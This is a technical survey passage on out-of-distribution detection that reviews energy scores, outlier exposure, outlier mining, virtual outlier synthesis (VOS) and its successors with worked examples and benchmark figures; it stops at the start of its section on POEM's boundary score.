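# Near-boundary outliers for out-of-distribution detection: POEM, virtual outlier synthesis and later methods

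## Detecting unfamiliar inputs, and training on outliers before 2022

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that fall outside what a machine-learning model learned to handle. An image classifier whose ten classes are all animals and vehicles assigns every picture to one of them, even a photograph of a house number. In medical diagnosis or autonomous driving, a confident answer to an unfamiliar input can cause harm, whereas a system that flags the input can refer it to a doctor or fall back on another sensor. In-distribution (ID) data are inputs drawn from the training distribution, and an OOD input is a test input that belongs to none of the training classes.

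Some detection methods also train the model on outliers, meaning examples from outside the training classes. Most outliers are too easy to help much, so since about 2017 researchers have looked for ones close to the edge of the training data, either by searching large collections of real images or by making artificial outliers.

### Why confidence misleads

A neural classifier processes an image in stages. The vector it computes just before its final layer is the image's feature vector, and the space of such vectors (or of some projection of them) is the feature space. The final layer turns the feature vector into one number per class, the logit $f_k(x)$, and the softmax function turns the $K$ logits into probabilities:

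$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. It measures only how far one class is ahead of the others. The probabilities always add up to one, with no share left over for "none of these", and they don't change if the same constant is added to every logit. An input with weak evidence for "cat" and even weaker evidence for everything else can therefore get the same confidence as a clear photograph of a cat.

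Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the problem occurs in a very common type of network, whose units output $\max(0,t)$ and are called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many polytopes, and inside each polytope the logits are an affine function of the input, $f(x) = Vx + a$. If an input $x$ is multiplied by an ever larger number $\alpha$, then from some point on $\alpha x$ stays inside a single polytope. Every logit then changes at a fixed rate as $\alpha$ grows, so the gap between the top logit and the rest widens without limit and the confidence tends to 1. This happens in almost every direction, provided that no two rows of $V$ are identical, which is a very weak condition.

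Pixel values have an upper limit, though, so an image cannot be infinitely far away, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images. The evidence for images is empirical. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) cite handwritten-digit classifiers that often reach 91% confidence on random noise.

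### Scores, thresholds and two metrics

A detector uses a score $S(x)$ that tends to be higher for familiar inputs, and a threshold $\gamma$. It accepts $x$ as ID if $S(x) \ge \gamma$ and rejects it as OOD otherwise. The simplest score is the softmax confidence. The threshold is usually set to accept 95% of ID inputs. It is chosen from ID data alone because nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs will appear.

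FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Suppose that of 20 ID test images, one scores 0.40, one scores 0.62 and eighteen score above 0.90. A threshold of 0.62 accepts 19 of them, or 95%. If three of ten OOD images score 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70 and the other seven score below 0.40, the detector accepts three of the ten, and the FPR95 is 30%.

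AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input, so chance is 50%. In the example there are 200 possible pairs. The eighteen high-scoring ID images score higher than all ten OOD images (180 pairs), and the other two score higher than seven each (14 pairs), which gives 194 out of 200, or 97%. The same detector has an excellent AUROC but still lets through nearly a third of the OOD images. FPR95 depends heavily on the least typical ID inputs, which is one reason papers report both.

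### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the information softmax throws away. The energy of an input is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

It is low when at least one logit is large. The detector uses $-E(x)$ as its score, so that familiar inputs come out higher.

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an ID image the logits (10, 2, 1). The exponentials sum to about 22,037, so the energy is about −10.0, and the confidence is 0.9995. If a foreign image has logits (7, −1, −2), every logit is lower by exactly 3, so the confidence is again 0.9995 but the energy is about −7.0. The two images can therefore be separated by a threshold on energy but not by one on confidence. Liu and colleagues show a similar real pair from a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). A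 CIFAR-10 image had a confidence of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while a house number from the SVHN dataset had a confidence of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11.

Switching from confidence to the energy score lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average FPR95 across six OOD test sets from 51.0% to 33.0%, with no retraining. The gain was smaller for the CIFAR-100 network, from 80.4% to 73.6%, and on SVHN images the energy score did slightly worse than confidence (85.8% against 84.6%).

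Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is theoretically aligned with the density of the data, so that high energy marks an unlikely input. This seems too strong for an ordinary classifier, which is usually trained on the cross-entropy loss, the negative log of the probability assigned to the correct class. Adding the same number to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not its cross-entropy, so the loss does not tie energy to density. Training still produces a useful energy gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but only as a by-product. Creating that gap deliberately requires including outliers in the loss.

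### Making outliers with a GAN

Lee and colleagues had used outliers in the training loss three years earlier. Their confidence loss is the usual cross-entropy on ID data plus a penalty on outliers, $\beta \cdot KL(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, p(x))$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $KL$ measures how far the predicted probabilities $p(x)$ are from the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$, which gives each of the $K$ classes probability $1/K$. Minimising the penalty pushes the classifier's confidence on outliers towards its lowest possible value.

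The choice of outliers mattered a great deal. In a toy problem with two Gaussian classes in the plane, Lee and colleagues first scattered 100 outliers over a square 100 units wide, and the trained classifier stayed overconfident in a wide area around the classes. When they instead placed 100 outliers in a square 40 units wide around the same classes, the classifier was confident only where there was training data. Its confidence was low even in the far corners of the large square, where it had seen no outliers. Enough outliers over the whole large square would presumably have had the same effect, but the space of images is far too large to fill that way.

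Training on real images had a similar problem. A network trained with CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as outliers learned to reject house numbers almost perfectly, with FPR95 falling from 86.3% to 0.2%. But it learned little about unfamiliar images in general. On LSUN, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes absent from training, FPR95 rose from 86.0% to 89.5%.

Lee and colleagues' remedy was to generate outliers at the edge of the training data with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. Normally the generator is trained only to produce images that pass for training data. Here its loss has a second term, the same KL penalty, which pushes it towards images on which the classifier is uncertain. The discriminator pulls the images towards the training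 data and the penalty pushes them away from its dense regions, so they should end up on the low-density border. Training alternates between updating the GAN and updating the classifier. In the CIFAR-10 test on LSUN scenes, FPR95 fell from 86.0% to 60.9%.

Lee and colleagues tuned the penalty weight, batch size and learning rate on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, so the test data were not truly unknown. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) also reports that the method's generated samples do not cover the entire ID boundary, even after much tuning. They lie close to the training data in some places and leave other parts of the boundary empty.

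### Outlier exposure with real images

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, replaced generated outliers with real ones. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be unsure about auxiliary outliers, which are real examples from outside the training classes. The penalty is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction. This equals the KL penalty of Lee and colleagues plus the constant $\log K$, so the two penalties have the same gradient, and the methods differ mainly in the source of their outliers. For CIFAR classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues drew random pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR.

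Fine-tuning for ten epochs (passes through the training data) cut the average FPR95 from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100. Here FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. This reverses the convention used above, so the two sets of FPR95 values are not interchangeable.

Hendrycks and colleagues also ran the GAN method with its default settings, without tuning it to each test set. On CIFAR-10, the FPR95 was 32.3% for the plain network, 37.3% for the GAN-trained network, and 11.8% for the GAN-trained network after fine-tuning on real outliers. GANs are sensitive to their settings, so the defaults may understate how well the method can perform, but they are closer to practice, where no sample of the future OOD inputs is available for tuning.

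The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from CIFAR-100, increasing the number of outlier classes from 10 to 30 raised the average area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better) from 78.5% to 85.1%. Using 50 classes added only another 0.2 points. Using 50,000 of the web images worked nearly as well as using the much larger number in the main experiments.

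In a side experiment directly relevant to the later search for near-boundary outliers, Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight in the loss. This improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly worsened detection of anomalies such as pure noise, which suggests that training on difficult outliers alone is not enough.

### The energy-regularised loss

Besides scoring inputs by energy, Liu and colleagues used energy to train the network. They kept random auxiliary outliers and replaced the uniform-softmax penalty with two squared hinge terms, which they added to the cross-entropy with a weight of $\lambda = 0.1$:

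$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{outliers}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2\big]$$

An ID image incurs a penalty when its energy is above the margin $m_{\text{in}}$, and an outlier incurs one when its energy is below $m_{\text{out}}$. The best margins for CIFAR-10 were −23 and −5. (The main text of the paper lists the candidate values the other way round, apparently by mistake, since with the two swapped the loss would no longer force a gap.)

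In the three-logit example, the ID image with energy −10 is 13 above its margin, so its penalty is about $13^2 = 169$. If the image with energy −7 serves as an outlier, it is 2 below its margin and its penalty is about 4. Training lowers the first energy and raises the second. This need not change the classification, because adding the same constant to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not its class probabilities.

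With the same outliers and training settings, the energy loss gave an average FPR95 of 3.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure, and 47.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 58.1%. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run. The CIFAR-100 results also varied widely between test sets, with an FPR95 of 29.0% on house numbers and 67.2% on iSUN, a set of natural scenes. The Mahalanobis distance from an image's feature vector to the training classes, a score that uses no auxiliary outliers in training, reached 26.1% on iSUN. The random web images used as outliers evidently did not cover large parts of the border between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

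*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) contains a theorem that helps to explain this. Consider an input $x$ drawn from an equal mix of ID data and outliers, and let $p$ be the probability that it is ID. Between the margins its expected penalty is $p\,(E - m_{\text{in}})^2 + (1-p)\,(m_{\text{out}} - E)^2$, and the minimum lies at

$$E^*(x) = p \, m_{\text{in}} + (1-p)\, m_{\text{out}}$$

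With the CIFAR-10 margins, an input that is equally likely to be ID or a training outlier gets an energy of −14. A detector that minimises the energy loss is therefore a two-way discriminator between the ID data and the particular outliers used in training. The loss does not constrain the energy where neither kind of example occurs, so the detector's behaviour there depends on how the network generalises.

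### Why a random outlier is often wasted

Once an outlier's energy is above −5, its hinge penalty and gradient are both zero, so it has no effect on that training step. A photograph that looks nothing like the ten CIFAR classes soon passes that threshold. Outlier exposure has no hard cut-off, but its gradient also approaches zero as the prediction nears the uniform distribution.

*ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) puts the argument in statistical form. In its model, the ID data are a Gaussian cloud around a centre $\mu$ in $d$ dimensions, and a detector is a ball that accepts whatever falls inside it. Far-away outliers lie outside both a well-centred ball and a badly centred one, so both detectors correctly reject all of them. Only outliers near the cloud can show which detector is better. If the auxiliary data also contain unlabelled ID examples, these count as errors against the better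 detector.

Their theorem concerns a learner that first estimates the ball from ID data, then keeps only the outliers whose distance from its centre falls within a chosen interval. A good detector needs on the order of $d/\gamma^2$ ID examples without auxiliary data, but on the order of $d/\gamma^4$ with the selected outliers, where $\gamma$ here is the margin between ID and OOD data. For $d = 10{,}000$ and $\gamma = d^{1/8}$, that is roughly 100 examples instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, the guarantee requires a number of auxiliary examples that grows with $1/\nu^2$, where $\nu$ is the fraction of them near the boundary.

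### Greedy mining

Outlier mining means choosing the most useful auxiliary outliers from a large pool. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues uses a classifier with $K+1$ outputs and takes the probability of the extra "outlier" class as the OOD score. Before each epoch, it draws 400,000 random images from the pool, scores them with the current network and sorts them from lowest to highest, so the images that the network scores as most similar to ID data come first. It then skips the first fraction $q$ of the list and trains on the next 100,000 images for one epoch.

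One version, NTOM, trains on the mined images unchanged. The other, ATOM, slightly perturbs half of them to make the network classify them as ID, which makes the detector more robust against deliberate attack.

The reason for skipping part of the list is contamination. Web images include near-duplicates of CIFAR pictures, and these come first in the sorting precisely because they are not really outliers. Chen and colleagues measured ATOM's FPR95 on unperturbed test images for several values of $q$:

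| Fraction skipped ($q$) | SVHN as ID | CIFAR-10 as ID | CIFAR-100 as ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% | 2.24% | 44.38% |
| 0.125 | 1.30% | 1.69% | 26.91% |
| 0.25 | 1.36% | 2.34% | 32.43% |
| 0.5 | 2.11% | 4.03% | 32.30% |
| 0.75 | 2.91% | 5.35% | 38.56% |

The web images contain hardly any near-duplicates of the house-number images, and the hardest outliers work best for that dataset. On CIFAR-100, the hardest outliers give the worst of the five results. With a different pool, a reduced version of ImageNet with far fewer near-duplicates, $q = 0$ was best for all three datasets. How many of the hardest outliers to skip therefore depends on how many near-duplicates the pool contains, and the user has to choose the amount on validation data. For CIFAR-100, validation picked 0.5, which was not the best value on these test sets.

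The evidence that mining helps is mixed. When Chen and colleagues replaced mined outliers with random ones but kept the adversarial training, FPR95 rose from 1.7% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.3% to 51.5% on CIFAR-100. A later comparison in *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022), which trained several methods on one network architecture with the reduced ImageNet pool, was less favourable. On CIFAR-100, NTOM had an FPR95 of 19.96%, while four methods with random outliers, including outlier exposure and the energy loss, scored between 19.25% and 19.54%. On CIFAR-10, NTOM was slightly better than the energy loss, at 4.4% against 4.6%. The methods also differ in their losses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of mining, but it gives little reason to think that greedy selection is enough. Ming and colleagues attribute NTOM's results to this greedy selection, which ranks the pool by a single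 current estimate of the network and ignores how uncertain that estimate is.

### Selecting outliers or synthesising them

By 2022 there were two ways to get better outliers than random ones. The first is to select real images from a pool, as NTOM does. This method needs a large pool, has to handle ID images hidden in it, and can't find outliers near parts of the boundary where the pool has no images. The second is to synthesise outliers, as the GAN of Lee and colleagues does. This needs no pool and in principle allows outliers anywhere along the boundary, but the generator has to find the boundary, cover all of it and stay out of the ID data.

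Two methods from 2022 took these approaches in feature space. POEM computes how close each real image in a pool is to the ID/outlier boundary and selects the closest for training. VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) samples virtual outliers, which are feature vectors that don't come from any image, from the low-density tails of Gaussians fitted to the training classes.

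## Virtual outliers from the tails of fitted Gaussians (VOS, February 2022)

*VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) samples virtual outliers in feature space instead of using an image pool or a GAN. A feature vector has about a thousand coordinates, far fewer than an image has pixels, so its distribution is easier to model.

The main application is object detection, in which a model draws boxes around the objects in an image and assigns each box a class. A street scene may contain several cars and a moose, a class the detector wasn't trained on. The image as a whole is then neither ID nor OOD, so the detector must judge each box separately. Du and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a standard detector that first proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies them. For ordinary image classification, the box is the whole image.

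### From stored features to a virtual outlier

During training, VOS keeps a queue of recent feature vectors for each class, taken from the layer just before the classification layer. Each training step adds new vectors and drops the same number of old ones, so the queue stays current as the network changes. Each queue holds 1,000 vectors for PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes, and 300 for BDD-100k, a set of driving scenes with 10 classes, some of them rare.

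From the $N$ vectors in the queues, VOS computes a mean for each class and one covariance matrix that all classes share. If $h_i$ is a feature vector, $y_i$ its class and $N_k$ the number of vectors in class $k$, then

$$\hat\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} h_i, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \sum_{i:\,y_i=k} (h_i-\hat\mu_k)(h_i-\hat\mu_k)^\top$$

The fitted Gaussians therefore have different centres but the same shape. This is a strong restriction, but estimating the covariance would hardly be feasible without it, because the detector's features have 1,024 dimensions and a matrix estimated from the 300 vectors of one BDD class would not be invertible. Pooling the ten classes gives 3,000 vectors. On PASCAL-VOC, queues of 50 vectors gave an AUROC of 77.0%, and queues of 1,000 gave 83.4%.

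VOS then samples vectors $v$ from each Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(\hat\mu_k, \hat\Sigma)$ and keeps those whose density is below a small threshold $\epsilon$. According to the paper's appendix, VOS sets $\epsilon$ implicitly by drawing 10,000 vectors per class and keeping only the least likely one, which makes 20 virtual outliers at a time for PASCAL-VOC and 10 for BDD-100k. Keeping the ten least likely vectors instead lowered AUROC from 83.4% to 74.3%. Du and colleagues used PASCAL-VOC images with added speckle noise as the OOD data for these tuning experiments, so they did not use the real test sets to choose settings.

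### How far out the tail is

"Low-likelihood region" suggests points well away from the class, but in high dimensions the least likely of 10,000 draws is not much farther out than the rest. The natural measure of distance here is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which rescales every direction by the spread of the data:

$$d^2(v) = (v-\hat\mu_k)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (v-\hat\mu_k)$$

For a Gaussian in $m$ dimensions, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2m}$. In 512 dimensions the mean is 512 and the standard deviation is 32. The most extreme of 10,000 draws has a squared distance of about 640, so it lies about 25.3 from the centre, only 12% farther out than a typical draw at 22.6. Taking a million draws would raise the difference only to about 15%. In the detector's 1,024 dimensions, the difference for 10,000 draws shrinks to between 8% and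 9%. In one dimension, the most extreme of 10,000 draws lies about six times as far from the centre as the median draw.

The density, however, falls by a factor of $e^{(640-512)/2} = e^{64}$ between the typical draw and the extreme one, because small differences add up over 512 coordinates.

The effect on the classification layer's output is even smaller. At any given distance from the class centre, the direction of a Gaussian draw in the rescaled space is uniformly random, and the logits depend on only as many directions as there are classes. So the logits of a virtual outlier scatter around those of the class centre only about 12% more widely than the logits of an ordinary draw. If real features followed the fitted Gaussians exactly, their energy would hardly differ from that of the virtual outliers. The gains from VOS therefore probably come partly from the ways real features depart from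 the fit, though Du and colleagues did not test this. Their plot of virtual outliers at the edge of the "person" cluster doesn't resolve the question, because it is a two-dimensional projection that distorts distances.

### Unlikely for one class, ordinary for another

VOS checks a draw's density only under the Gaussian that produced it. Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues (2023), in *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection*, objected that a vector unlikely for one class may be quite likely for another. Suppose two classes lie on a line, with centres at 0 and 6 and a standard deviation of 1 each. A draw from the first class at 3.9 is extreme for that class but only 2.1 standard deviations from the second centre. Training the detector to treat this draw as an outlier trains it to reject part of the second class.

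How often this happens depends on how well the features separate the classes. With a shared covariance, a draw from class A is more likely under class B exactly when it is nearer to B's centre. If the centres are a Mahalanobis distance $D$ apart, the probability of this for an ordinary draw is $\Phi(-D/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 16% for $D=2$, about 2% for $D=4$ and 0.1% for $D=6$. The extreme draws are only slightly farther out, so their rates are only slightly higher. The overlap should matter mainly for pairs of classes that the network tends to confuse.

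Kumar and colleagues tested the objection directly. Their variant VOS+ computes the density of each virtual outlier under every class and discards those that are likelier under a class other than their own. They trained on PASCAL-VOC and took OOD images from two other collections of photographs, MS-COCO and OpenImages:

| Method | FPR95, MS-COCO | FPR95, OpenImages | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
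| VOS | 48.2% | 52.7% | 2.4 h |
| VOS+ | 45.6% | 48.0% | 7.4 h |
| FFS | 44.2% | 45.1% | 2.2 h |

Removing the overlap helped, but the size of the improvement is unclear. In the original paper, VOS with the same network architecture scored 47.8% on MS-COCO and 48.3% on OpenImages, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.6 points over three runs. VOS+ improves on the MS-COCO score by about 2 points and barely improves on the OpenImages score.

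Their second objection is that the features may not be Gaussian. The feature layer commonly ends in a ReLU, in which case real features have no negative coordinates, but samples from a Gaussian regularly do. Kumar and colleagues instead proposed FFS (flow feature synthesis), which fits a normalising flow to the features of all classes together. A flow is an invertible network that maps a complicated distribution onto a standard Gaussian. FFS draws from that Gaussian, runs the flow backwards to obtain feature vectors, computes their exact density under the flow and keeps the least likely. Because one density covers every class, the test for low likelihood applies to all of them at once. FFS improved on VOS+ by 1.4 and 2.9 points, which is some evidence against the Gaussian fit, although the table doesn't include the spread over repeated runs.

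Kumar and colleagues also tried moving the samples to a likelihood threshold set by the least likely ID feature, which put the outliers, on average, right at the boundary. This worked less well than keeping the least likely of many random draws. They suggest this is because outliers confined to the boundary may not represent the space beyond it.

### From energy to a loss

VOS passes each virtual outlier $v$ directly to the classification layer, which turns it into logits $f(v) = W^\top v$. VOS then computes a weighted version of the energy score:

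$$E = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, e^{f_k}$$

The network learns the weights $w_k$ together with everything else, to compensate for large differences in the number of objects per class.

The aim is for ID objects to have negative energy and virtual outliers positive energy. Du and colleagues first write this as a 0/1 loss, in which $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise:

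$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\,\mathbb{1}\{E(v) > 0\} + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{1}\{E(x) \le 0\}$$

As printed, the formula has the wrong sign. When every outlier has positive energy and every ID object negative energy, both terms equal 1 and the sum is 2, its largest possible value. Minimising it would drive the energies the wrong way. The error has no practical consequence, because a 0/1 loss provides no useful gradient and VOS trains on a smooth replacement whose sign is right:

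$$L_{\text{uncertainty}} = \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\log(1+e^{-\phi(E(v))})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log(1+e^{\phi(E(x))})\big]$$

This is the loss of a logistic regression that separates virtual outliers from ID objects. The regression's only input is the energy, transformed by a network $\phi$ with one hidden layer of 512 units. If $\phi$ left the energy unchanged, an ID object with energy −10 would have a loss of about 0.00005. A virtual outlier would have a loss of about 7.0 at energy −7 and about 0.05 at energy +3. Unlike the hinge loss of Liu and colleagues, this loss has no margin beyond which an outlier stops contributing. Training pushes $\phi(E)$ higher for virtual outliers than for ID objects, but because $\phi$ is learned, the boundary need not be at an energy of exactly zero.

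The full objective adds $\beta \cdot L_{\text{uncertainty}}$, with $\beta = 0.1$, to the detector's losses for classifying objects and placing boxes. At test time VOS computes the ID probability $1/(1+e^{\phi(E)})$ for each predicted box and applies the usual 95% threshold to it.

Du and colleagues call the loss "hyperparameter-free" because it needs no energy margins, but its weight $\beta$ strongly affects the results. At $\beta = 0.5$, the FPR95 rose to 99.3%, and the mean average precision (mAP), the standard measure of how well a detector finds and classifies familiar objects, fell from 48.7 to 36.4. When the loss is introduced also matters. VOS adds it after two thirds of the training, when the features already separate the classes. Starting after 2,000 of 18,000 steps gave an AUROC of 78.6%, compared with 83.4% when starting after 12,000.

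### Results on object detection

Du and colleagues trained one set of detectors on PASCAL-VOC and another on BDD-100k, and tested both on images from MS-COCO and OpenImages that were meant to contain none of the training classes. All methods in the comparison used ID data only. The table gives the FPR95, with standard deviations over three runs for VOS:

| Method | VOC, MS-COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD, MS-COCO | BDD, OpenImages |
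|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 71.0% | 73.1% | 80.9% | 79.0% |
| Energy score | 56.9% | 58.7% | 60.1% | 55.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.5% | 96.3% | 57.7% | 60.2% |
| GAN outliers | 60.9% | 60.0% | 57.0% | 50.6% |
| CSI | 59.9% | 57.4% | 47.1% | 37.1% |
| VOS, ResNet-50 | 47.5 ± 2.9% | 51.3 ± 1.6% | 44.3 ± 2.0% | 35.5 ± 1.7% |
| VOS, RegNetX | 47.8 ± 1.1% | 48.3 ± 1.6% | 36.6 ± 0.9% | 27.2 ± 1.3% |

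All the baselines used ResNet-50, so the fair comparison is with the ResNet-50 row. On PASCAL-VOC, VOS beats the energy score by 9.4 points on MS-COCO, the paper's headline figure, and by 7.4 on OpenImages. On BDD-100k the closest competitor is CSI, which trains the network on rotated copies of its images as an extra task. VOS leads CSI by 2.8 points on MS-COCO and 1.5 on OpenImages, and the OpenImages lead is smaller than the standard deviation of VOS's own result. The much larger lead in the last row comes partly from a stronger network. VOS did not make the detection of familiar objects worse. The mAP was 48.9 on PASCAL-VOC (48.7 without VOS) and 31.3 on BDD-100k (31.2 without).

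The Mahalanobis row is relevant to the Gaussian assumption because that score also fits one Gaussian per class with a shared covariance, and it rejects inputs far from all of them. It accepted over 96% of the OOD objects on PASCAL-VOC, though it did much better on BDD-100k. Distance from these Gaussians was thus a very poor way to identify unfamiliar objects on PASCAL-VOC, yet virtual outliers from the same kind of Gaussian improved the detector. The comparison is imperfect because VOS refits its Gaussians during training while its loss reshapes the network.

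Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, found two faults in the benchmark. Du and colleagues had checked the OOD images by hand, but some still show people or dining tables, which are both PASCAL-VOC classes. The benchmark also counts every prediction on an OOD image as a mistake, so it penalises a detector for correctly recognising a person there and accepting the detection as in-distribution.

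The other fault is that FPR95 and AUROC count only the boxes a detector draws, so they don't measure how many unknown objects it overlooks. The ordinary BDD-100k detector drew no boxes on 59% of the OpenImages pictures, and the VOS detector drew none on 54%. Du and colleagues themselves report that their BDD-100k detector draws 25% more boxes on OOD images than the ordinary one. The two detectors' FPR95 values therefore refer to different sets of boxes.

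### Results on image classification

For classification, Du and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and averaged results over six OOD test sets. On a WideResNet, VOS had an FPR95 of 24.9%, compared with 33.0% for the energy score and 27.3% for Gram matrices, a score based on correlations between features. On a DenseNet, VOS had 22.5%, the energy score 27.4% and Gram matrices 23.1%. Classification accuracy on the WideResNet fell only slightly, from 94.84% to 94.68%. The improvement over the energy score is substantial, but the lead over the best baseline on the DenseNet is under one point, and the paper reports no spread for these results.

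The GAN baseline scored 37.3% on the WideResNet and 83.7% on the DenseNet. Hendrycks and colleagues published the same 37.3% for the GAN method under the reversed definition of FPR95. The WideResNet score may come from their paper, in which case it is not comparable with the rest of the column.

### What other outliers would have done

To find out how much depends on the choice of outliers, Du and colleagues replaced the virtual outliers with several alternatives. The detector was a ResNet-50 trained on PASCAL-VOC, with MS-COCO as the OOD data:

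| Source of outliers | AUROC | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None (energy score only) | 83.7% | 48.7 |
| GAN images | 83.7% | 48.5 |
| Blends of two ID objects (two settings) | 61.2%, 64.0% | 44.3, 46.9 |
| ID features plus fixed noise | 68.0% | 48.7 |
| ID features plus trainable noise | 66.7% | 48.6 |
| Pure Gaussian noise as features | 86.0% | 48.5 |
| Random background regions | 66.0% | 48.5 |
| Regions rated most likely to be background | 77.3% | 48.5 |
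| VOS | 88.7% | 48.9 |

Most of these outliers give worse results than using none. Blended objects, noisy copies of ID features and background regions each lower the AUROC by at least 6 points. Du and colleagues attribute the failure of background regions to their closeness to the ID data, which could also explain the failure of the noisy copies. An outlier is evidently not useful just because it is near the ID data.

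Pure Gaussian noise, which ignores the classes, still achieves nearly half of VOS's improvement over the plain energy score (2.3 of 5.0 points). The fitted Gaussians account for the rest. The comparison with GAN images and blends is harder to interpret, because training with them pushed the predictions towards uniform probabilities, so the loss may have differed as well as the outliers.

Real outliers still worked better than virtual ones. Outlier exposure with OpenImages pictures, with any overlap with PASCAL-VOC removed, reached an AUROC of 90.2%. VOS came within 1.5 points of that without any additional images.

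Replacing the logistic loss with the squared hinge loss raised the FPR95 on MS-COCO from 47.5% to 49.8% for PASCAL-VOC, which is within the spread, and from 44.3% to 54.3% for BDD-100k. Treating the virtual outliers as an additional class gave 65.3% for PASCAL-VOC and 53.0% for BDD-100k. Kumar and colleagues trained with outliers from their flow and found a clearer advantage for the logistic loss on PASCAL-VOC, with an FPR95 of 44.2% against 51.3% for the hinge loss.

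### Virtual outliers without class labels

VOS needs class labels to fit its Gaussians, and its detector learns to find only objects of the labelled classes, so it can't flag an unknown object if it never draws a box around it. *Towards Open-World Object-based Anomaly Detection via Self-Supervised Outlier Synthesis* (Isaac-Medina, Gaus and colleagues, 2024) addresses both limits with a method called OLN-SSOS. It starts from an object localisation network, which learns to put a box around anything that looks like an object, whatever its class. Before each pass through the training data, k-means clustering groups the features of the training objects into pseudo-classes. The method then follows the steps of VOS. It fits one Gaussian per pseudo-class with a shared covariance, takes the least likely of 10,000 draws as the outlier and applies a logistic loss to the energy.

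Isaac-Medina and colleagues measured average recall, which reflects how many of the unknown objects a system both locates and flags. With PASCAL-VOC as ID data and MS-COCO as OOD data, VOS reached 20.6%, OLN-SSOS 14.8% and a variant with the flow of Kumar and colleagues 17.8%, so class labels still helped on everyday photographs. OLN-SSOS did better than VOS on SIXray10, a set of baggage X-rays with firearms as the unknown objects, where it found 35.3% of them and VOS found 0.1%. On thermal surveillance images with vehicles as the unknown class, OLN-SSOS found 18.2% and VOS found none, but recall of familiar objects fell from 52.5% to 17.8%.

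Most of the improvement on X-ray and thermal images probably comes from the localisation network, because a firearm can't be scored if the detector draws no box around it. The synthesis step didn't need its 10,000 draws. In an ablation on PASCAL-VOC and MS-COCO, recall was highest with 300 draws per pseudo-class. The number is plausibly not critical, because in 512 dimensions the most extreme of 300 draws already lies about 9% farther from the mean than a typical one.

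### Du's account of the research programme

Du's doctoral dissertation, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), presents VOS as the first step of a larger programme. Du describes the general goal as minimising both the error on familiar inputs and the failure to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Minimising the second would normally require labelled OOD data, which virtual outliers make unnecessary. He thinks the lasting lesson of VOS is that outliers are easier to synthesise in feature space than in pixel space. The chapter on VOS reprints the 0/1 objective with the wrong sign.

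Du also writes that his research was the first to discover that object detectors may confidently mistake an unusual object for a familiar one. This is overstated, since Montoya and colleagues credit Dhamija and colleagues with formalising the problem in 2020, and the VOS paper cites that work.

The later methods in the dissertation each address a limitation of VOS. NPOS drops the Gaussian assumption. STUD takes unknown objects from video, using the familiar objects in one frame to pick out unfamiliar ones in later frames. Dream-OOD turns sampled outliers into images, because people can't judge from a feature vector whether an outlier is sensible. SIREN trains the network to make the ID features more compact. In the second part of the dissertation, Du returns to real data with methods that learn from unlabelled inputs collected after deployment, which are an unknown mixture of familiar and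 unfamiliar ones.

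## POEM's boundary score and how it picks outliers (June 2022)

Four months after VOS appeared, Ming and colleagues published POEM (Posterior Sampling-based Outlier Mining), which selects real images instead of synthesising outliers. Yixuan Li co-authored both papers, as well as the papers on NTOM and the energy loss, the two methods most similar to POEM.

### The boundary score

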